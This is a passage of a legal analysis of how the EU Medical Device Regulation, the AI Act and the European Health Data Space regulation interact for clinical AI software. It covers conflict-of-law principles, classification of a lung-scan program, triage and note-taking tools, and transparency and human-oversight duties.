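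In *Mayer Parry Recycling* (2003, case C-444/00), the CJEU had to decide whether "recycling" had the meaning given in the EU's general waste directive or in its directive on packaging waste. A British company that turned scrap metal, including old packaging, into material that steelmakers could melt down wanted official recognition as a recycler of packaging. The court held that the packaging directive prevailed in the situations it was specifically designed to regulate, and that the metal was not recycled until someone had made new steel from it. The legislature's intention was easy to establish because the general directive had itself provided for special rules on particular kinds of waste.

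Chakraborty and Setty apply the same idea to medical AI in an article for RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. They describe the MDR as the specific law and the AI Act as the general one. This makes sense if one compares the sectors the two laws cover, since the MDR covers medical devices and the AI Act covers AI in almost any sector.

The argument is less convincing given what the laws regulate. Packaging waste is a kind of waste, so every case under the packaging directive would otherwise fall under the general waste directive. The three regulations do not fit inside one another like this. Many medical devices contain no AI, most AI is not medical, and most health records have nothing to do with either. The MDR is specific to a type of product, the AI Act to a technology and the EHDS to a kind of data. The lung software falls under all three, and which law is most specific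 depends on the question.

| Question about the lung software | Law with the most specific rules |
|---|---|
| How much clinical evidence does it need? | MDR |
| Could its training data make it less accurate for some groups? | AI Act |
| How can the company apply to reuse records from hospitals across the EU? | EHDS |
| How should the company secure the link between the software and the patient record? | Disputed, since all three laws have a claim |

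A copyright case that Lenaerts and colleagues also cite illustrates the problem with mixed products. In *Nintendo* (2014, case C-355/12), Nintendo sued a seller of devices that bypassed the copy protection on its consoles. The EU has a special directive on copyright in software and a general one on copyright. Because a video game contains images and sound as well as software, the CJEU held that the general directive, not the special one, protected the game as a whole.

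By analogy, the AI Act would not displace the MDR for the lung software merely because the software uses AI. The analogy is limited because both copyright directives protected the same interest, whereas the MDR and the AI Act often address different risks. *Mayer Parry* suggests a more useful method: comparing individual provisions in the situation at hand rather than labelling a whole regulation as specific or general.

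### The later provision

A later rule normally prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), since the legislature presumably wants its latest decision to apply. Lenaerts and colleagues add that the later provision must be intended to limit or replace the earlier one, the same condition they attach to specific rules.

The MDR was adopted in April 2017, the AI Act in June 2024 and the EHDS in February 2025. Until the summer of 2026, a lawyer could argue that the EHDS, as the later law, should prevail over the AI Act where they conflict. The amending act of July 2026 made Articles 2(7) and 4a of the AI Act more recent than the EHDS, but Articles 2(9) and 8(2) still date from 2024.

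Even a single article can be hard to date. The first paragraph of Article 4a, for providers of high-risk systems, largely repeats the old Article 10(5). The second paragraph, for deployers and other providers, is new. A court could date the whole article to 2026, because Parliament and the Council voted on all of it. It could also date the first paragraph to 2024, on the view that lawmakers only moved an existing rule. The EHDS would then be later than the first paragraph and earlier than the second.

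The order will change again if lawmakers adopt the pending revision of the MDR, because the rewritten provisions of the oldest regulation would then be the newest of the three. But dates matter only as evidence of what the legislature wanted, and here they are poor evidence because the July 2026 act was mainly about simplification and delay. Under its fourth recital, authorities should avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", and none of its recitals suggests that lawmakers wanted to displace the EHDS.

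The two principles can also conflict when the older rule is specific and the newer one is general. Lawyers traditionally let the older, specific rule prevail. On that basis, a general AI Act provision would not override an MDR provision written for a particular device problem just because the AI Act came seven years later.

### The Charter of Fundamental Rights

The Charter has the same legal value as the treaties and therefore ranks above all three regulations. Courts must interpret every EU law in line with it as far as possible, as Lenaerts and colleagues explain. If that is impossible, the CJEU can declare the law invalid. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014, case C-293/12), it struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to store data about everyone's communications. National courts cannot strike down an EU law themselves and must refer the matter to the CJEU if they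 believe it is invalid.

In disputes over clinical AI, Charter rights will rarely all support the same side. The Charter protects personal data, private life, access to health care, freedom from discrimination and the freedom to run a business. A patient who objects to a company using their scan can rely on the right to data protection, but the company may need more data to correct software that often misses cancers in a particular group, whose members can rely on the ban on discrimination. Article 52 of the Charter allows limits on most of these rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. The Charter is therefore more likely to determine how far each provision reaches than to make one regulation prevail over another.

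### Who decides in practice

A company will normally have to choose which provision to follow long before a court considers the question. For example, the maker of the lung software might conclude that one provision of the AI Act is incompatible with one in the MDR, and design the product to follow the MDR.

The company's notified body is the first outsider to review that decision. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the Act's technical requirements form part of the company's existing MDR assessment. The notified body can refuse a certificate if it disagrees with the company's interpretation, and the company cannot ask a second body to assess the same product at the same time. The company can appeal, since the AI Act requires an appeal procedure to be available. But a notified body's view is not binding in other cases, so another notified body may accept the same argument from a competitor.

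Once the product is on sale, the national authority can reach its own conclusion. In France, ANSM could decide that the certificate rested on a mistake and order the company to change the software or withdraw it. The data protection authority and the health data access body may also be involved, because each applies its own law. The CJEU dealt with a similar problem in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023, case C-252/21), where the German competition authority had examined whether Facebook complied with the GDPR. The court allowed this, but required the authority to cooperate with the data protection authorities and not to depart from their decisions on the same conduct.

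The 2026 amendments include a similar rule, under which an AI authority that intends to give advice in an area covered by another EU law must consult the authorities responsible for that law, though only "as appropriate".

If the company challenges ANSM's order, a French administrative court decides the case and has to apply EU law. The company cannot take its question directly to the CJEU. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only a national court can ask for a preliminary ruling, in which the CJEU explains what EU law means. The procedure works as follows:

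1. The national court pauses the case and sends its questions to Luxembourg.
2. The parties, the member states and the Commission can submit their views.
3. The CJEU interprets the provisions but does not decide the dispute.
4. The national court applies that interpretation to the facts.

Lower courts may refer a question to the CJEU. A court whose decision cannot be appealed must do so unless the question does not affect the outcome, the CJEU has already answered it, or the answer is beyond reasonable doubt. A ruling takes roughly a year and a half on average. ANSM's order can remain in force during that time unless the French court suspends it, so the company could lose most of its customers before the CJEU rules in its favour.

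Probably no court has ruled on the three regulations together yet, because most of the duties that might clash do not apply until 2028 or 2029. The first CJEU judgment on how these duties combine is unlikely before 2030, since national proceedings and a reference to the Court take time.

### The weight of the joint guidance

Until then, the most authoritative reading of the MDR and the AI Act together is a list of frequently asked questions. The Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), and the Artificial Intelligence Board wrote it jointly and numbered it MDCG 2025-6 and AIB 2025-1. The European Commission announced its publication on 19 June 2025 (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). Both groups consist of representatives of all member states, with a Commission official chairing the MDCG and a member state chairing the Board.

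The guidance opens with a disclaimer that it is not a Commission document, that its views are not legally binding and that only the CJEU can give binding interpretations of EU law. A company therefore cannot be fined merely for departing from the guidance, but it can be fined for breaching one of the regulations even if it followed the guidance.

In practice, the guidance carries more weight than its disclaimer suggests. It reflects the shared view of national representatives whose colleagues will inspect the products, and notified bodies are likely to use it as a starting point. The CJEU sometimes refers to such documents. In *Snitem* (2017, case C-329/16), on software that helps doctors prescribe medicines, it cited Commission guidelines to support its interpretation. But a court can ignore guidance that does not fit the wording of the law.

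*MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explanation of the guidance by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, still listed the guidance as current in August 2026. According to OpenRegulatory, manufacturers can integrate the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system and documentation, as long as they still fully cover both sets of requirements. This is the approach of Article 8(2), and it also assumes that manufacturers can fully comply with both laws.

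The guidance covers the AI Act and the rules on medical devices and diagnostic tests, but not the EHDS. It also predates the amendments of July 2026, although updates were promised. The Commission must publish guidelines on Article 8(2) by 1 August 2027 to ensure consistency and avoid duplication. These will have a firmer legal basis than the joint document because the AI Act requires them. Like the joint document, though, they will not bind the courts and will cover only the product laws in Section A.

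### Acting without a ruling

The safest course for a company is a design that satisfies both provisions, even if it is more expensive. To rely on a permission that another law may block, the company needs a good legal argument, preferably one based on an express clause such as Article 1(8) of the EHDS.

If the company cannot obey both provisions, it should record its choice before it sells the product. The record should identify the exact provisions, explain why no interpretation reconciles them and state which clause or principle decides between them. It fits naturally in the technical documentation, which the notified body and the authority will both read. The company should review its reasoning whenever lawmakers amend one of the regulations. A careful record does not excuse a breach, but authorities must take intention and negligence into account when they set fines under the AI Act.

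The company can also ask the authorities in advance, ideally all of them together. By 2 August 2027, each member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or with other countries. In these supervised programmes, companies develop and test AI systems under a plan agreed with the authorities. Article 57(10), as amended, requires the national AI authorities to involve data protection authorities and other bodies whose remit covers the system, including those that provide access to data. A health data access body could therefore take part alongside the device authority.

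The sandbox also protects a company from fines for breaching the AI Act if it follows its plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith. The same applies to other laws if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance. The company remains liable for any harm it causes to patients.

None of these steps fully protects the company against a later judgment. When the CJEU interprets a provision, its interpretation normally applies from the date the provision came into force, and the court rarely limits the effect of a ruling to the future. If the company chose the more convenient interpretation in 2028 and the court rejected it in 2031, the company would have been in breach for three years.

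## Classification as a medical device, a high-risk AI system and an EHR system

Two regulations can conflict only over a product that both cover, so a company has to classify its software before it can determine which provision prevails. Each regulation has its own test, and a product can meet any one of the three without meeting the others. The MDR classifies software by the medical purpose its manufacturer gives it. Classification under the AI Act depends on whether the product needs a third-party check before sale or has a use listed in the Act. The EHDS test depends on what kind of health data the software handles and who uses it.

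### Medical purpose under the MDR

Article 2(1) of the MDR defines a medical device as a product, including software, that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Under Article 2(12), authorities determine the manufacturer's intention from the label, the instructions, the sales material and the clinical evaluation. If a company labels a program "for research only" but sends hospitals a brochure about the tumours the program finds, the program has a medical purpose.

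The CJEU explained what this means for software in *Snitem*, its 2017 judgment on prescribing software. Philips sold a program, already CE-marked as a medical device, for intensive care and anaesthesia units. A 2014 French decree required a separate national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips and the trade association Snitem challenged the decree because member states may not obstruct the sale of CE-marked devices, but they could win only if the program was in fact a device.

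The court held that software is a device if one of its functions uses an individual patient's data to detect, for example, contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The software does not have to act on the patient's body. A program that only stores, collects and transmits records is not a device, even in a hospital, and neither is one that only displays the warnings from a drug manufacturer's leaflet.

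Under *Snitem*, if a hospital program has a billing module and a module that checks doses, only the dose checker is a device and needs the CE marking. The case arose under the older directive on medical devices, but the MDR kept the same structure and added prediction and prognosis to the list of medical purposes, so the reasoning still holds.

### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The MDR divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Annex VIII contains the classification rules, and Rule 11 covers software. The last two columns of the table below follow the joint guidance of the MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board, which matched MDR classes to the AI Act.

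| Type of medical device software | MDR class | Notified body needed? | High-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes | Yes |
| The same, if the decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb | Yes | Yes |
| The same, if the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III | Yes | Yes |
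| Monitors physiological processes | IIa | Yes | Yes |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb | Yes | Yes |
| All other medical device software | I | No, unless it has a measuring function | No, unless it has a measuring function |
| Software of any class that a hospital makes and uses itself under Article 5(5) | Any | No | No |

Rule 11 leaves little software in class I, because most software that tells a doctor something useful about a patient informs a decision on diagnosis or treatment. Its wording could also put much of it in class III, since almost any wrong medical decision may, in bad circumstances, kill someone. The MDCG's guidance, first issued in 2019, softens this by considering how ill the patients are and how much the decision depends on the software. Under this guidance, a program that diagnoses acute stroke from a brain scan is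 in class III, while one that only gives doctors background information about equally ill patients can be in class IIa.

### The two conditions in the AI Act

Software must first be an AI system, which Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output. A dose calculator that applies a formula written by a pharmacist would normally fall outside the definition. An AI system is then high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions:

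- The system is itself a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, such as the MDR, or is a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market or into service.

The AI Act's third-party condition depends on the MDR, because the third party is a notified body and a device's MDR class determines whether its manufacturer needs one. The MDCG explains that high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device to a higher MDR class.

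The labels can be confusing, because a class IIa program is in the second-lowest MDR class but is "high-risk" under the AI Act. Chakraborty and Setty noted that the two scales do not match. The mismatch is not a conflict in itself, because each label brings its own duties and a program's class IIa status does not prevent a company from meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Article 6(2) provides a separate route into the high-risk category, through the uses listed in Annex III, and has no third-party condition. Most of the list concerns other fields, such as recruitment and policing, but some entries extend to health care. *Essential Services*, from the European Commission's help pages for companies, gives the example of a system that public authorities use to choose whom to invite for preventive screening. The system is high-risk if it evaluates whether each person is eligible, but not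 if it only identifies people who need preventive care and nobody uses its output to rank or exclude them.

In May 2026 the European Commission also published its detailed *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover both routes. They are not binding, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software company Secure Privacy, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

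The Commission's draft guidelines and *Snitem* may lead to different results for products with several modules. Under *Snitem*, a manufacturer assesses each module separately. Under the draft, several AI systems that form part of a larger one may count as a single system, which is high-risk as a whole if one module has an Annex III use, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). A hospital software suite could therefore be a medical device only in part but a high-risk AI system as a whole. The manufacturer can reduce this tension by selling the modules as separate products.

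### Why the narrower "safety component" changes little

The European Union's July 2026 amendments narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

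These changes matter for AI built into a larger device. For example, an AI feature in a CT scanner that reminds staff to order supplies now clearly falls outside the definition. A feature that sets the radiation dose stays within it, because a malfunction could harm the patient. The law firm Taylor Wessing welcomed the change as a way to exclude "purely ancillary AI features" from the high-risk category.

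The lung software does not benefit from the amendments, which narrowed only the part of Article 6(1) on safety components. The article also covers AI systems that are themselves regulated products. In the European Commission's draft, an AI system is itself the product if the company places it on the market independently, it has its own intended purpose and an Annex I law regulates it directly. Most diagnostic software meets these conditions, so it can still be high-risk even if its manufacturer proves that it has no safety function.

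Under Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment does not count towards high-risk classification if a product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This could keep a class I device with a wireless connection out of the high-risk category, if the radio rules are the only reason it needs such an assessment. The provision cannot exclude a class IIa device on this basis, because the notified body's assessment is meant to protect patients.

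### EHR systems and devices that connect to them

The EHDS definition of an EHR system covers software that lets people store, transmit, import, export, convert, edit or view certain categories of health data. The manufacturer must intend the software for health care providers treating patients or for patients viewing their own data. These "priority categories" are patient summaries, electronic prescriptions, records of dispensed medicines, medical images and their reports, test results, and discharge reports. The definition does not mention medical purpose or risk. A simple program that displays laboratory results to doctors can therefore be an EHR system, even though it is not a medical device under *Snitem*.

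The maker of an EHR system must show that the system's two standard components meet the requirements in Annex II of the EHDS, and must affix the CE marking. The EHDS chapter on EHR systems does not apply to general-purpose software used in a health care setting, such as a word processor.

Under Article 27 of the EHDS, a medical device manufacturer that claims its device is interoperable with the standard components of record systems must prove that the device meets the relevant Annex II requirements. The same applies to providers of high-risk AI systems that are not medical devices. A manufacturer or provider that makes no such claim has no duty under Article 27, but hospitals that need every product to work with their record system will probably insist on the claim when they buy.

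The line between an EHR system and a connected device is less clear than Article 27 suggests. The lung software shows CT scans to radiologists and sends a finding to the patient's record. Scans and imaging reports are both priority categories of health data, and the company intends the software for doctors treating patients, so the definition of an EHR system, read literally, covers it. But many devices display or export such data, and if all of them were EHR systems, Article 27's rule for devices would have little effect. A court that tries to give each provision some effect should therefore treat the software as a device that connects to a record system. The company can avoid most of the risk by meeting the Annex II requirements whichever reading is correct.

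### The lung software, step by step

1. **Medical device.** The company says that the program finds spots that look like lung cancer. It analyses an individual patient's scan for the purpose of diagnosis, so it is a medical device.
2. **MDR class.** Radiologists use the finding to decide on biopsies and treatment, which puts the program in at least class IIa. A missed cancer can delay treatment and seriously harm the patient, which points to class IIb. A strict reader of Rule 11 would say that a missed lung cancer can be fatal and choose class III.
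3. **High-risk AI system.** The program learned from earlier scans to recognise cancer, so it is an AI system. It is also itself a product under the MDR, and it needs a notified body in class IIa, IIb or III. The company can therefore be sure that the program is high-risk before it has settled the argument about its class.
4. **EHR system.** The better view is that the program is not an EHR system. It falls under Article 27 once the company claims that it works with the standard components of hospital record systems.

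One entry in Annex III may complicate the AI Act step. It covers biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by sensitive attributes inferred from their bodies or behaviour. Osborne Clarke cites an example from the Commission's draft in which a system infers health data from patients' gait and assigns them to early or advanced stages of disease. The firm advises makers of tools that stratify patients, including for cancer staging, to check this entry carefully. The lung software marks a spot on an image and does not sort patients into groups, so it should fall outside the entry. A later version that graded patients by cancer stage would be less clearly outside it.

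### Software in class I

A machine-learning app might predict fertile days for couples who want to conceive. The MDCG's software guidance gave a similar app, based on a statistical algorithm, as an example of class I. The manufacturer certifies its own app, so the third-party assessment condition is not met and the app is not high-risk under Article 6(1). Parts of the AI Act still apply, including its bans on certain practices, which do not depend on the MDR class.

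Osborne Clarke disagrees, arguing that manufacturers of class I software cannot avoid high-risk status by self-certifying. It relies on a passage in the European Commission's draft about laws, such as the one on toys, that let manufacturers skip the notified body if they apply official technical standards. The Commission treats products under those laws as needing third-party assessment whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses.

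The MDR, by contrast, lets manufacturers self-certify ordinary class I software without applying any such standards, so a manufacturer that self-certifies has not opted out of a stricter procedure. The draft's reasoning therefore does not apply to class I. The MDCG's table supports this view, and RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* also places simple, self-certified class I devices outside the high-risk category. Taylor Wessing writes more cautiously that some of them "may" fall outside it.

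The limit of class I therefore also affects how the AI Act applies. The Commission's proposed changes to Rule 11 would alter the reach of both laws if lawmakers adopted them.

### Software that a hospital builds for itself

To rely on Article 5(5) of the MDR, a hospital that develops its own lung scan reader must keep the software in-house, justify why no equivalent product on the market would do, work under a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review its experience with it. It may not produce the software on an industrial scale. Since companies already sell lung scan readers, the hospital would need a good reason for making its own, such as treating children with a rare lung disease whose scans the commercial products handle badly.

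No notified body assesses such a device, so according to the MDCG it does not meet the third-party condition and is not high-risk under Article 6(1), whatever its MDR class would otherwise be. A hospital could therefore run the software without following the AI Act's rules on training data and human oversight, while a company selling identical code would have to follow them.

Article 6(1) of the AI Act applies to products that must undergo third-party assessment. Article 5(5) of the MDR removes that requirement for the hospital's program, so Article 6(1) does not cover it, even if it is as dangerous to patients as the company's. Under the Commission's draft, a manufacturer cannot change a product's AI Act status by choosing a different procedure, but Article 5(5) does not offer a choice between procedures. The MDR's general safety requirements still apply to the hospital. The exemption leaves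 a gap in the AI Act's protection but creates no conflict, because the MDR does not stop a hospital from following the high-risk rules voluntarily.

The hospital also loses the Article 5(5) exemption if it shares the program with a clinic that is a separate legal entity. It would then be an ordinary manufacturer and need a notified body, and the program would become high-risk.

### An AI note-taking tool

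Many doctors now use tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A tool that only turns speech into text and arranges it under headings stores and transmits information and has no medical purpose of its own. A mistake can still hurt a patient, for example if the draft omits "no longer" from "no longer takes blood thinners". But under the MDR, the manufacturer's intended purpose decides whether a product is a medical device, and the possible harm affects only the risk class of a product that qualifies.

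The tool becomes a device if the company adds a function that suggests diagnoses or warns that a newly prescribed drug does not suit the patient. The dose-checking function in *Snitem* was of this kind. Summarising tools are closer to the border, because selecting what matters in a conversation involves some judgement. But a summary that restates what the doctor and patient said is hard to call a diagnosis.

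Without a medical purpose, the tool cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1), and it does not appear in Annex III. The Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a comparable tool that transcribes and summarises conversations between officials and benefits applicants. That tool does fall within an Annex III use, but Article 6(3) exempts it as a narrow procedural aid if the official is present and can check the summary.

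The note-taker may face stricter rules under the EHDS than the lung software. If it lets doctors edit discharge reports or update patient summaries, it fits the definition of an EHR system. Article 27's lighter treatment for connected products would not apply, because it covers only medical devices and high-risk AI. A company that has kept its tool out of the MDR and the high-risk category could therefore still have the full duties of an EHR system manufacturer, starting in March 2029 for patient summaries.

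### A general-purpose chatbot used for diagnosis

Under the MDR, an ordinary chatbot would become a device if its maker advertised it to clinics as a diagnostic aid, even if the terms of service said that it gives no medical advice. A doctor who enters a patient's symptoms and asks for possible diagnoses does not make it a device.

The European Commission takes a broader view of intended purpose in its draft on the AI Act. If the maker presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the maker's other material promotes them.

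A diagnostic chatbot can normally be high-risk only under Article 6(1), as a product that the MDR covers, because Annex III does not list diagnosis as such. The European Commission also accepts in its draft that the AI Act does not extend the product laws to new products. Whether a general chatbot is a high-risk diagnostic system therefore depends on the MDR's narrower concept of purpose, not on the broad view in the passage above. That broad view does apply directly to uses that Annex III lists, such as emergency triage, so a chatbot maker that wants to stay out of the high-risk category should clearly exclude those uses in all its material.

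Responsibility can also pass to the hospital. If a hospital instructs a general chatbot to interpret test results and offers it to its doctors, it has given the software a medical purpose. The hospital would then need either to meet the conditions of Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation or to obtain a certificate. Where the change makes the system high-risk, the hospital becomes the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. The chatbot's maker must then provide the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The July amendments clarified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation and information about known limitations and failure modes.

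### Emergency triage software

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises emergency services, or triages patients in emergency care. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a system that ranks patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is. They exclude tools that only transcribe emergency calls, schedule appointments or estimate how long a patient will occupy a bed. A system that only shows rescuers the location and body temperature of casualties is covered by point 5(d), but the exception for procedural and preparatory tasks applies.

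Some of these systems are also medical devices. A program that uses a new patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to calculate how urgently they need a doctor would probably be in class IIb or III under Rule 11, because it assesses an individual patient's condition and a wrong answer could be fatal. It is high-risk under Article 6(1) as a device and also appears in Annex III as triage software. A simpler program that orders patients by the urgency levels nurses have already assigned performs no clinical assessment and would normally be high-risk only under Annex III.

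If a hospital builds the triage program for itself, the program does not need a notified body, so Article 6(1) does not apply. But the European Commission states in the draft that triage systems outside Article 6(1) are high-risk through Annex III. An in-house lung scan reader is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules, but an in-house triage program is not.

In July 2026, lawmakers settled which assessment procedure applies to a system classified as high-risk by both routes. Under the last paragraph of Article 43(3), the provider follows the procedure in the product law, here the MDR. Lawmakers did not say when the high-risk duties begin for such a system. Under Article 113, those duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems classified under Article 6(2) and Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems classified under Article 6(1) and Annex I. The triage device falls into both groups. The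 Commission's draft gives both dates without mentioning the overlap.

The case for December 2027 is that each half of Article 113 applies independently, and nothing in the article removes a device from Annex III. The European Commission's draft states that triage systems that are devices shall "also" be high-risk under Article 6(1), which suggests that this classification adds to the one under Annex III. Osborne Clarke likewise reads the draft as applying both routes concurrently. Article 43(3) supports this reading because it contains a rule for systems that belong to both groups, which would be unnecessary if belonging to one excluded a system from the other.

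The case for August 2028 rests partly on the draft itself, which elsewhere seems to place qualifying triage devices under Article 6(1) and all other triage systems under Annex III. The European Union's reasons for the delay, late standards and late authorities, also apply to triage devices. A triage device needs the same kind of notified body as the lung software, so it seems odd to require the triage device to be ready eight months earlier. Existing notified bodies have until 28 January 2028 just to apply for designation under the AI Act.

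The case for December 2027 is stronger. Article 113 postpones the device route in Article 6(1) until August 2028, so only Annex III can classify the program before then. Even if Article 6(1) took priority over Annex III, it could hardly do so before it applied. The argument from notified bodies is also weaker than it looks, because the amending act lets existing notified bodies assess AI systems in the meantime under certain conditions.

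The two dates do not strictly conflict. A company that complies from December 2027 satisfies both halves of Article 113, because the later date does not require companies to wait. The dates are in tension, however, if lawmakers meant the later one as a grace period for all devices, since the earlier one would then defeat part of that purpose.

The difference matters most for a product launched between the two dates, because Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market. If the company launches its triage device in March 2028 and the later date applies, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements, subject to the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. If the earlier date applies, every unit sold without meeting those requirements breaches the Act.

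The question still matters after August 2028 because some AI Act duties apply only to systems on the Annex III list. These include registration in an EU database and, for public hospitals, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. If a triage device belongs to both groups, the company and its customers have these duties as well as those that apply to the lung software. A company that plans to sell triage software should prepare for both routes, starting with December 2027, unless the Commission's final guidelines clearly adopt the later date.

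## Transparency and human oversight duties

Once the lung software counts as both a medical device and a high-risk AI system, its maker must explain it to the hospital and design it so that a radiologist can overrule it. The MDR and the AI Act both contain duties of this kind. The EHDS will also give patients the right to see who opened their records and to hide parts of them from doctors.

These duties start in stages: the AI Act's reach the lung software in August 2028, and the patients' rights cover scans from March 2031.

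| Subject | MDR | AI Act | EHDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The manufacturer gives users instructions and warnings (Annex I). | The provider gives the hospital what it needs to interpret the output (Article 13). | Patients can read their own key records (Article 3). |
| Control | The manufacturer reduces the risk of use errors through design (Annex I). | The provider makes oversight possible (Article 14) and the hospital appoints the overseers (Article 26). | Patients can restrict doctors' access to their data (Article 8). |
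| Logs | No general rule on logs of use | The system logs events automatically (Article 12), and whoever controls the logs keeps them for at least six months. | Patients can see who accessed which data, for at least three years after each access (Article 9). |

### What the manufacturer must design and explain

The July 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's rules on oversight but did not change them. Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts shows no change to Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26.

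Article 13 of the AI Act requires software to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured in testing, the circumstances known to reduce that accuracy, and the risks of foreseeable misuse. They must also describe the oversight measures, the software's expected lifetime and the hardware it needs.

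Article 13 requires the provider to report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". It therefore does not ban neural networks whose reasoning nobody can explain. The maker of the lung software can probably comply by marking the exact location of each suspected cancer on the scan and stating how often the program finds cancers of different sizes on different scanners.

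Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the radiologist must be able to:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the software at all;
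- stop the software, so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

Article 12 requires the software to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the company and the hospital can trace faults and monitor its use. The article prescribes specific log entries only for certain biometric systems, so the company has to decide what the lung software records. A useful log would show the software version, the output and whether the radiologist accepted it. The company or the hospital keeps the logs, depending on whose servers run the software.

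To avoid a conflict with privacy law, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. If such a law requires earlier deletion, the company can delete the logs without breaching the AI Act.

### How the MDR ranks safeguards

Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to deal with risks in a set order. They must first eliminate or reduce a risk as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. If a risk remains, they must take protective measures, such as alarms, where appropriate. Only then may they rely on information, such as warnings, and, where appropriate, training.

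If the lung software misses more cancers when a scan is blurred, the company should first try to make it read blurred scans reliably or reject them. If some still get through, the company can add an on-screen alert. A warning in the manual comes last, and the company cannot skip to it if a better design is possible.

The MDR also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account users' knowledge and working conditions. If radiologists often mistake the symbol for "no finding" for the symbol for "scan not analysed", the manufacturer has to change the symbols. Manufacturers must also tell users about any remaining risks.

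### What the hospital must do

Article 26 of the AI Act gives the hospital duties that have no real counterpart in the MDR. The hospital must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff follow the instructions for use. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to depart from the software's result would lack that authority.

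The hospital must also monitor the software. If it has reason to think that the software may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authority. As far as it controls the input data, the hospital must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the software's purpose. For example, it should not run children's scans through a program intended for adults.

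As an employer, the hospital must tell affected staff and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at the workplace. This may matter particularly to radiologists, because their employer could also use a log of accepted and rejected findings to see how often each of them overrules the software.

The exemption for older products in Article 111(2) covers "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers. A hospital that uses a version first sold before 2 August 2028 can therefore avoid the obligations in Article 26 while the exemption lasts.

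### Does Article 14 rely on the weakest safeguard?

The MDR ranks information for users last among risk controls, while Article 14 of the AI Act relies on a person to notice and correct the software's mistakes. A manufacturer might conclude that the AI Act promotes the safeguard that the MDR least prefers.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act ranks risk measures in almost the same order as the MDR: design first, then mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, then information and training. Under Article 14(2), human oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. Article 14 is largely a design duty, because a manual alone cannot give a radiologist a way to reject a finding.

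The MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), the joint guidance on the two laws, supports this reading. It treats oversight as a possible risk management measure and applies the MDR's order of priority for risk controls to it. The maker of the lung software therefore cannot justify leaving a fixable defect in the program by pointing out that a radiologist checks every scan.

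Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or something similar, but stopping a highly autonomous surgical robot halfway through a cut could injure the patient. According to the MDCG, the design should not allow human intervention in critical parts of such an operation if it would put the patient at risk. Article 14 leaves room for this, because it requires control only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and a stop must bring the system to a safe state. The manufacturer could let the surgeon interrupt the robot only at points where it can withdraw safely.

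The MDR and the AI Act can favour different designs when a company must choose between accuracy and interpretability. Suppose version A of the lung software finds 94 of 100 cancers but only marks the spot, while version B finds 91 and also shows which features of the spot led to the result. If only the software's performance is considered, the MDR's requirement for the safest feasible design favours A. Article 14 of the AI Act favours B if the extra information helps radiologists recognise mistakes. The company should compare how many cancers radiologists find with each version, since patient safety depends on the combined performance of radiologist and software. If radiologists find 96 with A and 98 with B, B is the safer design under both laws, provided it does not cause more false alarms.

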